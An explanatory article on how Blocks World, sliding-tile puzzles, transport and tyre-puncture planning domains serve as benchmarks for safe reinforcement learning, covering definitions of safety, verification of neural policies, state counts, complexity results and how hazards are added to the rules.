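# Classic planning domains as tests for safe reinforcement learning

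## The three domains and what safety means for a learning agent

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a course of action leading from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have long tested their methods on small artificial problems with exact rules, such as Blocks World, in which a robot hand stacks blocks on a table; the sliding-tile puzzle; and transport tasks, in which a vehicle delivers packages. In the original problems, the worst outcome is a long plan or no plan. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, added states that count as failures and actions that can go wrong, then trained neural networks to act in the altered problems. Several research teams have since used such versions to test whether a learned agent reaches its goal without entering a failure state.

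### The rules

A planning domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of objects and action rules. An instance specifies the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

Blocks World has a set of blocks, a table with room for all of them, and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put a held block down on the table, or stack it on another block. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) gives these rules in everyday English and adds that the hand must be empty before it takes a block, and that the block must be clear, meaning that no other block lies on it. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats block stacking as a learning task, always counts the table as clear.

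Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This takes six actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. An agent that puts A on B before B is on C has to take A off again, because the hand can lift only one block at a time.

The best-known sliding-tile puzzle, the 8-puzzle, has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. Only a tile next to the gap can move, by sliding into it. Suppose the top two rows read 1 2 3 and 4 5 6, and the bottom row reads gap, 7, 8. If the goal is for the bottom row to read 7, 8, gap, the agent slides 7 to the left and then 8 to the left. Most instances are harder, and the agent must temporarily move correctly placed tiles out of position to get another tile into place.

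Transport tasks vary more in their details. In Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 version, one truck moves along a straight road and has four actions: drive forward, drive backward, pick up and drop. In a small instance, the truck and two packages start at the first of three locations, and both packages must reach the third. Carrying them together takes six actions, while carrying them one at a time takes ten. Only the longer plan is safe if the last stretch of road is a bridge with a load limit of one package.

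### States, actions and outcomes

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the truck, it consists of the truck's position, its load and the number of packages at each location. An action model formally describes when each action applies and what it changes. *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning (Extended Paper)* (2019) gives an example from a Blocks World without a hand. The action "Newtower" moves a block x from a block y to the table. It applies when x is on y and x is clear. Afterwards, x is no longer on y, x is on the table, and y is clear.

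In the classical versions, each action has exactly one outcome. In non-deterministic versions, an action can have several outcomes, and the agent does not choose which one occurs. In Vinzent and colleagues' Blocks World, any move can fail, which leaves the block where it was and adds one to a cost counter. A fixed list of actions is then not enough, because the fourth action may depend on a third that failed. The agent needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state regardless of what happened before.

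Reinforcement learning is a way to obtain a policy by trial and error. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the usual formal frame, the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), which is a number the agent receives for an action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, not on the history. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the average over all possible runs of

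r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Discounting makes late rewards worth less. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for completing the delivery, the six-action truck plan has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and the ten-action plan only 0.9⁹, about 0.39. An agent that learns from this reward alone will therefore load both packages.

Q-learning, the method behind most of the policies discussed here, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state and action: the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm corrects its estimate:

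Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and is zero when the run has ended. The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. In the tile instance above, let every estimate start at 0, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal. The first time the agent slides tile 8 into its goal position, the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. The next time it slides tile 7 from the starting position, the estimate for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the goal one step at a time. During learning, the agent also sometimes tries random actions, since it cannot otherwise discover that an action it rates poorly is good. After learning, the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

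A table with one entry per state and action works for toy instances, but instances in the literature have far too many states. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 networks take one number per state variable as input and output one score per action. They have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, which is tiny by current standards. Training worked poorly when there were many actions, so the team kept the list short. Their Blocks World has one action for each block and one for the table. Choosing "B" lifts block B if the hand is empty and puts the held block onto B if it is not.

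### Three meanings of "safe"

Nothing so far distinguishes an unsafe policy from a slow one. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for bad events from the reward, but the penalty's size then determines which plan scores higher. If the truck's run continues after an overloaded crossing, a penalty of 0.1 still leaves the quick plan ahead, at 0.52 against 0.39. A penalty of 1 reverses the order. Researchers who want safety to be a requirement rather than another term in the reward have three main ways to state it.

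One is to keep a separate account for costs and cap its average. In a constrained Markov decision process the agent receives a cost cₜ beside each reward rₜ, and the task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over runs and d is the budget. This suits costs that accumulate, such as wear or fuel. For rare disasters it is a loose requirement. Let each overloaded crossing cost 1, leave discounting aside and set d = 0.1: the constraint then admits a policy that overloads the bridge once in every tenth run, and equally one that overloads it twenty times in every two-hundredth. With discounting, late failures almost vanish from the account. At γ = 0.9, a failure after fifty steps weighs about 0.005.

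*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) uses the term "constrained Markov decision process" in a different sense. Its definition has a set of safe states instead of a cost budget, and the agent must stay within that set from every permitted starting state.

A tighter requirement bounds the probability that a run ever fails, say at one in a hundred. This is the same as an undiscounted cost budget in which only the first failure in a run counts. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, apply the probability bound to Blocks World, the 8-puzzle and Transport. They assume the worst permitted starting state, and the worst choice wherever the model leaves an outcome open without giving a probability. In their Blocks World, blocks drop onto the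 table at random, and too many blocks on the table is a failure. For one policy on four blocks, they placed the maximum failure probability between 17 and 19 percent, which satisfies a bound of 20 percent. For several policies on six and eight blocks, it was above 95 percent.

The strictest requirement is that no run fails at all. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, express it through a value V(s) that is 1 if s is a failed state and otherwise equals the value of the worst state to which the policy's action can lead. A policy is safe from s exactly when V(s) = 0. To find out whether any policy could be safe from s, one sets V to 1 in failed states and 0 elsewhere, then repeats

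V(s) ← min over actions a of ( max over outcomes s′ of V(s′) )

until nothing changes. States that still have the value 0 are safe states: from each of them some policy can avoid failure with certainty. The calculation has the same shape as Q-learning's, except that the worst outcome takes the place of the average one. Probabilities drop out entirely, and a slip that happens once in a million moves counts as much as one that happens every second time. In a finite model this amounts to a probability bound of exactly zero.

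Requiring "no failure on any run" can be too strict. Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 experiments also included Racetrack, in which a car must not hit a wall. Other versions of that domain have a slippery road on which the driver's action may fail. The team left this feature out because if every action can fail, a crash is always possible and no policy is safe. Whether the requirement is reasonable therefore depends on which mishaps the modeller allows and whether the agent has a way to stay clear of them.

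### During training or afterwards

All three requirements leave open whether they apply during training or only afterwards. An agent that learns by trial and error on a real truck must be safe from its first day, so someone has to stop dangerous trials before they happen. An agent that learns in a simulator can overload the bridge repeatedly, and this helps Q-learning because a penalty lowers the agent's estimates only once the agent has received it. Boetius and Leue explicitly allow unsafe behaviour during training in a simulation, where it does no harm, but not once the agent is in use. Puzzle domains fit this approach well because the agent can simply restart after a failure.

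Safety after training is a property of the finished policy together with its environment. Marzari and colleagues separate checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs, and they warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still fail over a long run as small errors build up. In the planning domains, the check has to cover whole runs because picking up a second package breaks no rule but causes a problem at the bridge two or three actions later.

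### Reaching the goal and avoiding failure

In the reach-avoid task, which combines both demands, the agent must reach a goal state without first entering a failed state. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, define the task by three formulas over the state variables. The start formula φ₀ picks out the permitted starting states, the goal formula φG the goal states, and the failure formula φF the failed states. Other papers call φF the unsafety condition, though "failure condition" is plainer. A policy is unsafe if at least one of its possible runs from a permitted starting state enters a failed state before reaching any goal state. Otherwise it is safe.

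For the three blocks above, φ₀ could be "C is on A, and A and B are on the table", φG could be "A is on B and B is on C", and φF could be "three blocks are on the table". Suppose a policy moves C back and forth between the top of A and the top of B forever. This policy is safe because there are never more than two blocks on the table, but it is useless because it never achieves φG.

No safe policy does any better in this instance. The goal requires C to be at the bottom, on the table. When the hand puts C there, A and B must not both be directly on the table, so one must already be on the other. But the hand can stack A and B only while C is on neither of them, and since the hand is holding a block at that point, C must already be on the table. If the goal were only to have B on C, the agent would reach it safely in two actions. An instance can therefore have safe policies even when none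 of them can reach the goal.

Putrich and colleagues point out the same gap in their definition, and it also appears in trained networks. They report how often policies reached the goal and how often they failed in runs from 50,000 sampled starting states. One network, which steered a truck along a line of locations with icy stretches, failed in fewer than 1 percent of runs but reached the goal in about 0 percent. Its failure rate alone would have made it look excellent. A policy can also stay safe by halting. In Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 set-up, a run stops when the network picks an action that does not apply, and a stopped run can no longer fail.

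Most work on these domains uses the strictest of the three meanings and applies it after training. Researchers define a failure condition, train a network in simulation, freeze it, and then look for a run from any permitted start that meets the condition. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the 2022 version of this check requires full access to the network's inner workings and a formal model of the decision problem. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) state that the policy is trained on one criterion and tested on another. Training maximises an average in which goal rewards can outweigh failure penalties, while the test covers the worst outcome of every action, and the goal is relevant only as a place where a run may safely end.

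## Why researchers choose these domains

Blocks World, the sliding-tile puzzle and transport tasks were standard problems decades before anyone used them to test safety, so safety researchers could reuse existing planners, instance generators and mathematical results. In the basic versions of these domains, an agent can also correct any mistake it makes, which matters for safety testing.

### How they became standard

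Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that took English commands about a simulated table of blocks. His blocks came in different sizes and colours and included pyramids, as Gupta and Nau (1992) mention in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. The usual planning version has only plain cubes. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, supplied the notation, in which each action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. The "Newtower" action described earlier has this form.

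The three-block instance from the previous section, with C on A at the start and a tower of A on B on C as the goal, is called Sussman's anomaly because Gerald Sussman made it popular, though Allen Brown proposed it. A planner that treats "A on B" and "B on C" as separate tasks must undo the first one it completes, whichever order it chooses. If it starts with A on B, it has to take A off again, as described earlier, while starting with B on C leaves A under two blocks. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, a web page about their research, call the domain by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s.

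The sliding-tile puzzle is older than the computer. Sam Loyd fuelled a craze for it by offering 1,000 dollars to anyone who could swap tiles 14 and 15, according to *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026), which collects results on how many moves the hardest puzzle positions need.

Transport tasks are prominent largely because of the planning competitions, in which research groups run their planners on the same published problems. Helmert (2001) notes in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* that eight of the thirteen domains in the 1998 and 2000 competitions were transport problems of some kind. One was Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages within and between cities. Blocks World was among the other five.

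Machine learning researchers then borrowed the domains from planning. In 2001 Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens published work on relational reinforcement learning, which describes a state by its objects and their relations instead of a fixed list of numbers. According to *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2021), this work produced a separate Blocks World policy for each of three simple goals: building one tower, putting every block on the table, or putting one particular block on another. The policies carried over to some degree to other numbers of blocks, between three and ten.

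Fern, Yoon and Givan (2006) write in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* that the value estimates in that line of work did not generalise well when the number of objects changed. Their system therefore learned a policy directly, without a value estimate for every state. It made its own practice problems by starting in a random state, taking n random actions and using some of the facts in the resulting state as the goal. Every problem made this way has a solution, because the random walk is one. When n is small, even a random policy sometimes reaches the goal and earns a reward, and the system raised n as its policy improved. The system came second of three entrants in one track of the 2004 probabilistic planning competition, against programs that people had written by hand for each domain. To the team's knowledge, no learning system had entered a planning competition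 before.

### Counting the states

In Blocks World without a hand, a state is a set of stacks. To count the states for four blocks, write the blocks in a row, which gives 4! = 24 orders, and cut the row at k − 1 of its three gaps to get k stacks. It makes no difference where on the table a stack stands, so divide by the k! orders of the stacks:

- one stack: 24
- two stacks: 24 × 3 / 2 = 36
- three stacks: 24 × 3 / 6 = 12
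- four stacks: 24 × 1 / 24 = 1

The total is 73. For n blocks the same argument gives

Σ (n! / k!) · C(n − 1, k − 1), with k running from 1 to n,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to place the cuts. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, lists the totals up to 18 blocks.

A hand adds 52 states, because it can hold any one of the four blocks while the other three form one of 13 configurations. This brings the total to 125. Kvarnström (2018) gives the same figure in *Automated Planning*, another lecture course.

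In the 8-puzzle, eight tiles and a gap can fill nine cells in 9! = 362,880 ways, but an agent can reach only half of them from any given start. Each slide exchanges the gap with a tile. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each slide also moves the gap to a cell of the other colour, so returning the gap to its starting cell takes an even number of exchanges. Swapping two tiles and leaving everything else in place would take an odd number, so it is impossible. That leaves 9!/2 = 181,440 reachable states for the 8-puzzle and 16!/2, about 10¹³, for the 15-puzzle.

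A transport problem with L locations, p packages and one truck without a load limit has L × (L + 1)ᵖ states, because the truck can be at any location and each package can be at any location or in the truck. Three locations and two packages give 48 states, or 30 if the packages are interchangeable, as in Vinzent and colleagues' version.

| Domain | Small instance | Medium instance | Large instance |
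|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World without a hand | 4 blocks: 73 | 10 blocks: 58,941,091 | 18 blocks: about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sliding tiles | 8 tiles: 181,440 | 15 tiles: about 1.05 × 10¹³ | 24 tiles: about 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| One truck, distinct packages | 3 locations, 2 packages: 48 | 5 locations, 5 packages: 38,880 | 10 locations, 10 packages: about 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

A computer can go through every state in the left-hand column almost instantly, but any claim about all the states in the right-hand column needs an argument that covers many of them at once.

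### Any solution is easy, a shortest one is hard

A two-step strategy solves every solvable Blocks World instance: put all blocks on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. With n blocks, this takes at most 2n moves. Gupta and Nau describe a slightly better method, which moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can. Its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Selected papers on planning*, report that plans from such methods were on average well below this limit, and that by 1996 their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second.

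Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so a method that always found one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size) would also solve a large family of other difficult problems in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. A and D are in each other's way, so the agent must first put one of them on the table. The choice is easy with a single deadlock, but when many overlap, putting down a well-chosen block can resolve several at once, and it is hard to find the best set of blocks to put down. Sussman's anomaly contains no deadlock, and the simple method solves it in the fewest possible moves.

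Sliding-tile puzzles follow the same pattern. The parity check shows whether a solution exists, and *Improvements in Sub-optimal Solving of the (n² − 1)-Puzzle via Joint Relocation of Pebbles* (2016) reports that a known algorithm finds one on an n-by-n board in a number of moves proportional to n³ at worst. Deciding whether k moves are enough is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a "yes" is quick to check.

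Demaine and Rudoy (2017), in *A simple proof that the (n² − 1)-puzzle is hard*, use an almost finished board to show why the shortest solution is hard to find. At a few scattered points, three neighbouring tiles have to change places in a cycle. Each cycle takes at most 18 moves once the gap arrives, but the points are so far apart that nearly all the moves go into travel. The gap shifts tiles as it travels and has to return along the same path to restore them. The best route therefore follows the shortest network of horizontal and vertical lines that connects all the points, and finding that network is a known NP-hard problem. An agent can still get reasonably close to the optimum, because a polynomial-time method finds solutions within a constant factor of the shortest, according to *Playing Games with Algorithms*.

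In transport tasks, the difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists depends on fuel. Helmert shows that if vehicles never run out, it is enough to check whether usable roads connect each package's position to its destination. Finding a shortest plan is again hard, even with a single vehicle. His proofs of this use road grids and maps where every two locations are directly connected, so they do not cover the truck on one straight road in Vinzent and colleagues' experiments. If fuel is limited, even deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. For example, if every location has fuel for one departure and the vehicle starts where there is one package for each location, it has to visit every location without leaving any of them twice. This is the Hamiltonian path problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

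*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* finds that many planning domains are easy to solve but hard to solve in the fewest steps. This makes them convenient for testing learned policies. A policy that never reaches the goal has failed at something a short program can do. When a policy succeeds, researchers can compare the length of its run with that of a good plan, even where nobody can compute the shortest one.

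### From small instances to large ones

Because the rules stay the same at every size, researchers can train a policy on a few blocks and test it on many. Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020), in *Generalized Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on four blocks and tested on 5 to 100. They represented each state as a graph with one node per block and the relations between blocks on the edges. They added a matching graph for the goal. Their graph neural network applies the same weights at every node, so it accepts any number of blocks. The agent received a reward of 1 if it met the whole goal within a time limit, and nothing otherwise.

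Rivlin and colleagues tested a search guided by the learned policy on 50 new instances per domain, with ten minutes for each, and compared it with Fast Downward, a leading conventional planner. In four of five domains, the learned system examined fewer states than the planner, and simply following the policy was enough in most instances. In Blocks World, the learned system was also faster. The exception was Logistics, where the policy was trained with one or two packages in two or three cities. It did well on instances of that size but failed with 8 to 40 packages in up to 15 cities. The researchers suspect that the shared vehicles caused the failure, because sending a truck for one package can disrupt the delivery of another, but they did not test this.

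Janisch and colleagues measured in more detail how performance declines as the number of blocks grows. They trained eight networks on five blocks, picked the best one and ran it without search on 1,000 random problems for each number of blocks from 2 to 30. It solved 98 percent of problems with 10 blocks, 78 percent with 20 and 54 percent with 30. The limit of 100 moves per problem was sufficient in principle, because the two-step strategy needs at most 60 moves for 30 blocks. Training on ten blocks from the start failed completely, although the network trained on five solved almost all ten-block problems. With more blocks, an untrained agent hardly ever reaches the goal by chance, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

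Policies in the safety experiments often work for only one problem size. The networks in Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 experiments have a fixed number of inputs, so adding a block means training a new network. The problems are also smaller, because a statement about every possible run is much harder to obtain than a success rate on a sample of problems. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann's 2026 experiments use four, six and eight blocks, which in the basic domain have 73, 4,051 and 394,353 configurations.

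### What the advantages cost

The most obvious attraction of these domains is that they have known answers. For the 8-puzzle, a computer can find the shortest solution from every reachable state, and the longest of these takes 31 moves. The maximum for the 15-puzzle is 80 moves, and *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* reports that 17 states need that many. For the 24-puzzle, the maximum is known only to be between 152 and 205. Shortest solutions become harder to compute as the instances grow. In Blocks World, Janisch and colleagues compared their agent's plans with the shortest ones only up to ten blocks, because beyond that the shortest plans took too much computation to find. Slaney and Thiébaux offer a dedicated program that finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks.

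Control over size is useful only if the instances are a fair sample, which is easy to get wrong. With four blocks, a program that picks the number of stacks at random and then fills them would put every block separately on the table in a quarter of its instances, although this is only one of 73 possible states. Slaney and Thiébaux avoided this bias by writing a generator that gives every Blocks World state the same chance. Sliding-tile puzzles have a different problem, since half the instances are unsolvable if a program shuffles the tiles freely. Even in a fair sample, size is only a rough guide to difficulty. A fifty-block instance without deadlocks is easy to solve in the fewest moves, while a smaller one with many deadlocks may be hard.

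Verifiers, the programs that prove properties of every run, need a formal action model, and a complete one for these domains fits on a page. The proof applies only to the model, however, and Fern and colleagues describe the assumption of an idealised, deterministic world as a common criticism of these domains. The notation also allows many impossible states. In the version of Blocks World with a hand, 29 true-or-false facts describe four blocks, which gives 2²⁹, or 536,870,912, combinations. By Kvarnström's count, an agent that starts with all blocks on the table can reach 125 of them. The rest include states in which a block stands on itself. Whoever writes the start condition has to exclude such states, or a verifier may report failures that could never happen.

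Domains that share a name can have different rules, so results from different decades are less comparable than they look. Versions of Blocks World differ in whether they include a hand and whether the goal specifies the complete state or only part of it. Test conditions also differ: Rivlin and colleagues allowed ten minutes of search per instance, while Janisch and colleagues allowed 100 moves and no search, so comparing 100 blocks with 30 does not show which system is better. Janisch and colleagues also note that an exact comparison with the 2001 work would require careful reimplementation.

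Finally, experiments need little computing power. Rivlin and colleagues ran theirs on one desktop computer with a single consumer graphics card. Janisch and colleagues' agent took about four hours to learn to solve every five-block problem, making some 19 million moves along the way. The domain has 501 configurations, and so about 250,000 pairs of start and goal, which works out to around 76 moves per pair. Because simulated moves take so little computation, it is easy to overlook how much trial and error the result depends on.

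### The dispute over toy problems

Researchers have long complained that artificial domains mislead the field. Helmert asks whether every planner does well on a domain because the planners are strong or because the task is simple. In a 2002 paper, Bertoli, Cimatti, Slaney and Thiébaux wrote that new approaches to planning under uncertainty were still unproven on real problems, since researchers had tested them "only on toy benchmark problems". They worked on restoring power after a fault in an electricity network. In this problem, the planner has incomplete information about the initial situation, cannot observe everything, cannot predict the effects of all its actions and has to decide in real time.

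A year earlier, two of these four authors, Slaney and Thiébaux, had published the best-known defence of toy domains, *Blocks World Revisited* (2001). They welcomed the trend towards real applications but objected to the "fashionable disparagement" of artificial problems. They argued that Blocks World had a bad name largely because researchers understood it poorly, designed poor experiments and learned little from them. To remedy this, they studied the domain itself and provided methods for generating random instances, the best special-purpose algorithms as a standard of comparison, and an analysis of which instances are hard and what structure a planner has to exploit. In 1997 they had joked that colleagues might call them cranks for not working on truck schedules like everybody else. They wrote then that someone has to find out why planning is hard, not just complain that it is, and that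 artificial domains permit both theorems and systematic experiments.

The history of Blocks World supports their diagnosis. Researchers had used it mainly to illustrate conflicts such as Sussman's anomaly, in which achieving one part of the goal undoes another. Gupta and Nau proved that these conflicts are not what makes the domain hard. They also asked several prominent planning researchers how difficult it is to find a shortest plan when the goal fixes the position of every block. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously difficult. This special case is as hard as the general problem. Researchers cannot reliably interpret scores on a favourite example when experts disagree about such a basic property of it.

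The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Defenders of these domains value them for showing why a method succeeds or fails, and don't promise that a method that works on blocks will work on a power grid. The 2002 paper objects to testing only on toy problems. For safety research, the stronger criticism is that the models are deterministic, since an agent whose actions always succeed faces no accidents. The versions with hazards partly address this by letting actions go wrong.

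### Every move can be undone

The basic versions are harmless because each action can be reversed by another. In Helmert's rules for Blocks World without a hand, a move takes the top block of one stack and puts it on another stack or on the table. The block is still on top afterwards and its old place is free, so the agent can put it back. With a hand, putting a block down reverses picking it up, and unstacking reverses stacking. A tile that has just slid into the gap can slide back, and Demaine and Rudoy rely on this when they send the gap back along its path. A truck can drive back along a two-way road and pick up again what it has dropped.

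These versions therefore have no dead ends, provided the instance was solvable to begin with. After any k moves, an agent can reverse them from last to first and then follow any plan that works from the start. This wastes at most 2k moves. A policy can still loop forever without reaching the goal, but the goal always remains reachable.

Small changes to the rules remove this protection. In the competition domain Mystery, a vehicle uses up fuel at each location it leaves, and no action replaces that fuel, so the vehicle can get stranded with packages on board. Some irreversible actions are harmless, though. In one elevator domain from the 2000 competition, passengers get off only at their destination, so although they can't board again, they never need to.

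Some classic puzzles already allow mistakes that an agent cannot undo. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level cannot be solved. Janisch and colleagues limited each Sokoban run to 200 steps, partly to get their agent out of such positions during training.

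## How a hazard is added to a harmless puzzle

An agent in the basic versions of these domains can undo every move, so a safety test has nothing to detect. The modeller has to add the hazard, usually by defining a failure condition and letting some actions go wrong. Each change takes only a few lines of the action model, but small differences in those lines determine whether a safe policy exists and whether it can still reach the goal.

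### Blocks, tiles and a bridge

In their Blocks World, Vinzent and colleagues limit the number of blocks on the table to one fewer than the total. Among thousands of configurations, only the one with every block on the table breaks this limit. The two-step strategy from the previous section passes through that configuration, so an agent that strictly follows the strategy fails.

A failed move in this version leaves the block in place and only raises the block's cost counter, so it can never overfill the table. Such failures make no difference to safety if the policy doesn't take the counters as input, because its input stays the same and it tries the same move again. A policy that does take them as input may choose differently after a failure, perhaps by putting the last block down. Vinzent and colleagues trained both kinds of policy and found that taking costs into account sometimes made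 verification infeasible.

The start condition keeps the number of starting states small. The blocks are numbered, and each must start on the table or on a block with a higher number, so each way of dividing the blocks into stacks gives exactly one arrangement. Six blocks can be divided into stacks in 203 ways, which leaves 202 starting states after excluding the failed arrangement. With eight blocks, there are 4,139 starting states.

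For the 8-puzzle, the team chose one tile and one cell at random, and the agent fails if that tile enters that cell. This rules out 8!/2 = 20,160 of the 181,440 reachable states, or one in nine. Slides can fail in the same way as block moves. The agent can never be trapped, because the gap has at least two neighbouring tiles and at most one is the chosen tile.

The starting arrangements for the 8-puzzle also follow an ordering rule. The tiles are divided into two groups of three and one group of two, and each group must appear in numerical order. There are 9!/(3! · 3! · 2!) = 5,040 such arrangements, and the forbidden cell removes 140 of them. That leaves 4,900, the number Vinzent and colleagues report, so they cannot have removed any arrangement for having the wrong parity. If the goal fixes the position of every tile, half of these starts can never reach it because their parity is wrong.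 They can still be used to test safety alone, since a run that never reaches the goal can still enter the forbidden cell. However, even a good policy would have a low success rate across all 4,900 starts.

The Transport instance has ten locations and fifteen packages, and the last stretch of road is again the bridge with its limit of one package. The truck can start at any of the nine locations before the bridge, and each package can start at one of those locations or on the truck. The packages are interchangeable, so there are 1,307,504 ways to distribute them and, with nine possible positions for the truck, 11,767,536 starts. Vinzent and colleagues describe no failing actions for the truck, so the difficulty lies in the variety of starts. If the truck is carrying more than one package, the agent has to unload all but one to cross safely. If the truck and all fifteen packages are waiting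 at the bridge, carrying the packages over one at a time takes 59 actions, while a single overloaded crossing would take only 31.

Even this simple hazard is awkward to express as a formula, because a failure condition describes a single state and crossing the bridge overloaded is an event. The condition "the truck is at the far end with two or more packages" comes close, but it is also met when the agent picks up two packages it has already delivered there, which doesn't endanger the bridge. Adding a variable that records an overloaded crossing would avoid this but increase the number of states.

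### Roads with ice

In all three of these puzzles, every state that is not a failure is safe, because the agent can always put a package down, slide a different tile or move a block back and forth. A truck driving at speed, however, can be in an unsafe state before it fails. Jain and colleagues introduced the one-way line and the two-way line, in which a truck moves along a row of locations and can change its speed by only one unit at a time. It has to stand still to pick up or drop a package. Driving past either end of the line is a failure. Attempts to speed up or slow down may fail, and packages may fall off while the truck is moving.

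If the brakes always work, and in each step the truck lowers its speed by one and then moves as many locations as its new speed, a truck at speed 3 rolls two locations, then one, and then stands still. If only two locations remain, it has not failed yet, but no policy can prevent the failure. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, draws the same distinction between a car that is going too fast to brake and a car that has crashed. Because the decision that causes the failure comes before the failure, a test on these roads has to check decisions several steps back.

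Cascioli and colleagues use six versions of the line domains and attribute action failures to icy roads. A safe policy exists for every version except the one-way icy road without a parking action. On that road, the truck can stay safe only by completing its deliveries, which ends the run. But it may slide past a package it should have picked up, and then cannot turn round to fetch it.

Trucks can therefore pass the test only because of that one extra action, but it also lets them pass without delivering anything.

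The agent's decisions still matter after an unsafe start. Cascioli and colleagues compare such a start to driving on ice, where nobody can guarantee safety but a driver should still not run a red light. In their view, the agent should stay safe wherever it can, even if some starts offer no guarantee.

### Damage that no action can repair

When every block in a Blocks World is on the table, nothing is damaged and the agent could start stacking again. The run ends only because this state meets the failure condition. Some domains in the probabilistic planning competitions instead make damage part of the action rules.

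The ordinary Blocks World in the 2004 competition has a mild hazard. Whenever the agent picks up a block or puts one down, the block falls onto the table with probability 0.25, which wastes time but does no permanent damage. In Exploding Blocksworld, from the same competition, every block starts with an explosive charge. Each time the agent puts down a block whose charge has not yet gone off, the charge explodes with probability 0.3 and destroys whatever is directly underneath, either another block or the table. The agent can no longer move a destroyed block or put anything on a destroyed block or table.

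An explosion leads to a dead end, where the goal can no longer be reached, if the agent still has to build on the destroyed block, but little is lost if the goal does not involve that block. A plan that puts three unexploded blocks on the table leaves the table intact with probability 0.7³, or about 34 percent. Since each block explodes only once, a careful agent can repeatedly put a block down on something it does not need until the block explodes, which takes a little over three attempts on average. Only an agent that plans for the explosion before it happens has a reason to take these extra steps.

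In Tireworld, another domain from 2004, a car drives between towns and may get a flat tyre. The domain came in two versions with the same roads and punctures. In the version with only a goal, a flat tyre without a spare can leave the car stranded for ever. In the version with rewards, the driver can call for roadside assistance at a high cost, so the goal always remains reachable. Whether the harm is permanent depends only on whether the modeller includes roadside assistance.

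Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux later designed Triangle Tireworld, which became part of the 2008 competition, to expose planners that ignore such dangers. One such planner is FF-Replan, which *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) uses in experiments on how agents learn action rules. According to the paper, FF-Replan treats each action as if it had a fixed result, plans on that basis, and replans when something else happens. This works well with slipping blocks, because there is always another plan after a slip, but there is none after a puncture far from any spare tyre.

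In Triangle Tireworld, every drive to the next town causes a puncture with probability 0.5. The car starts without a spare and can carry one. On the smallest map, the direct route to the goal passes through one town, which has no spare tyre. The long way round passes through three towns that each have one, and a side road leads from the first of these to the town on the direct route. All roads are one-way. A puncture on arrival at the goal does not matter, so the routes compare as follows:

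| Route | Drives | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 50% |
| First spare, then the side road | 3 | 75% |
| Long way round | 4 | 100% |
| Side road only if the first spare is still unused | 3 or 4 | 100% |

The last row is a full policy, because its choice depends on what has happened. If the car reaches the first town with its tyres intact, it loads the spare and takes the side road, prepared for one puncture. If it had to use the spare on arrival, it goes the long way round. This policy takes 3.5 drives on average and never strands the car. A puzzle in which permanent harm is possible can therefore still have a safe and successful policy, provided the agent accepts a longer route.

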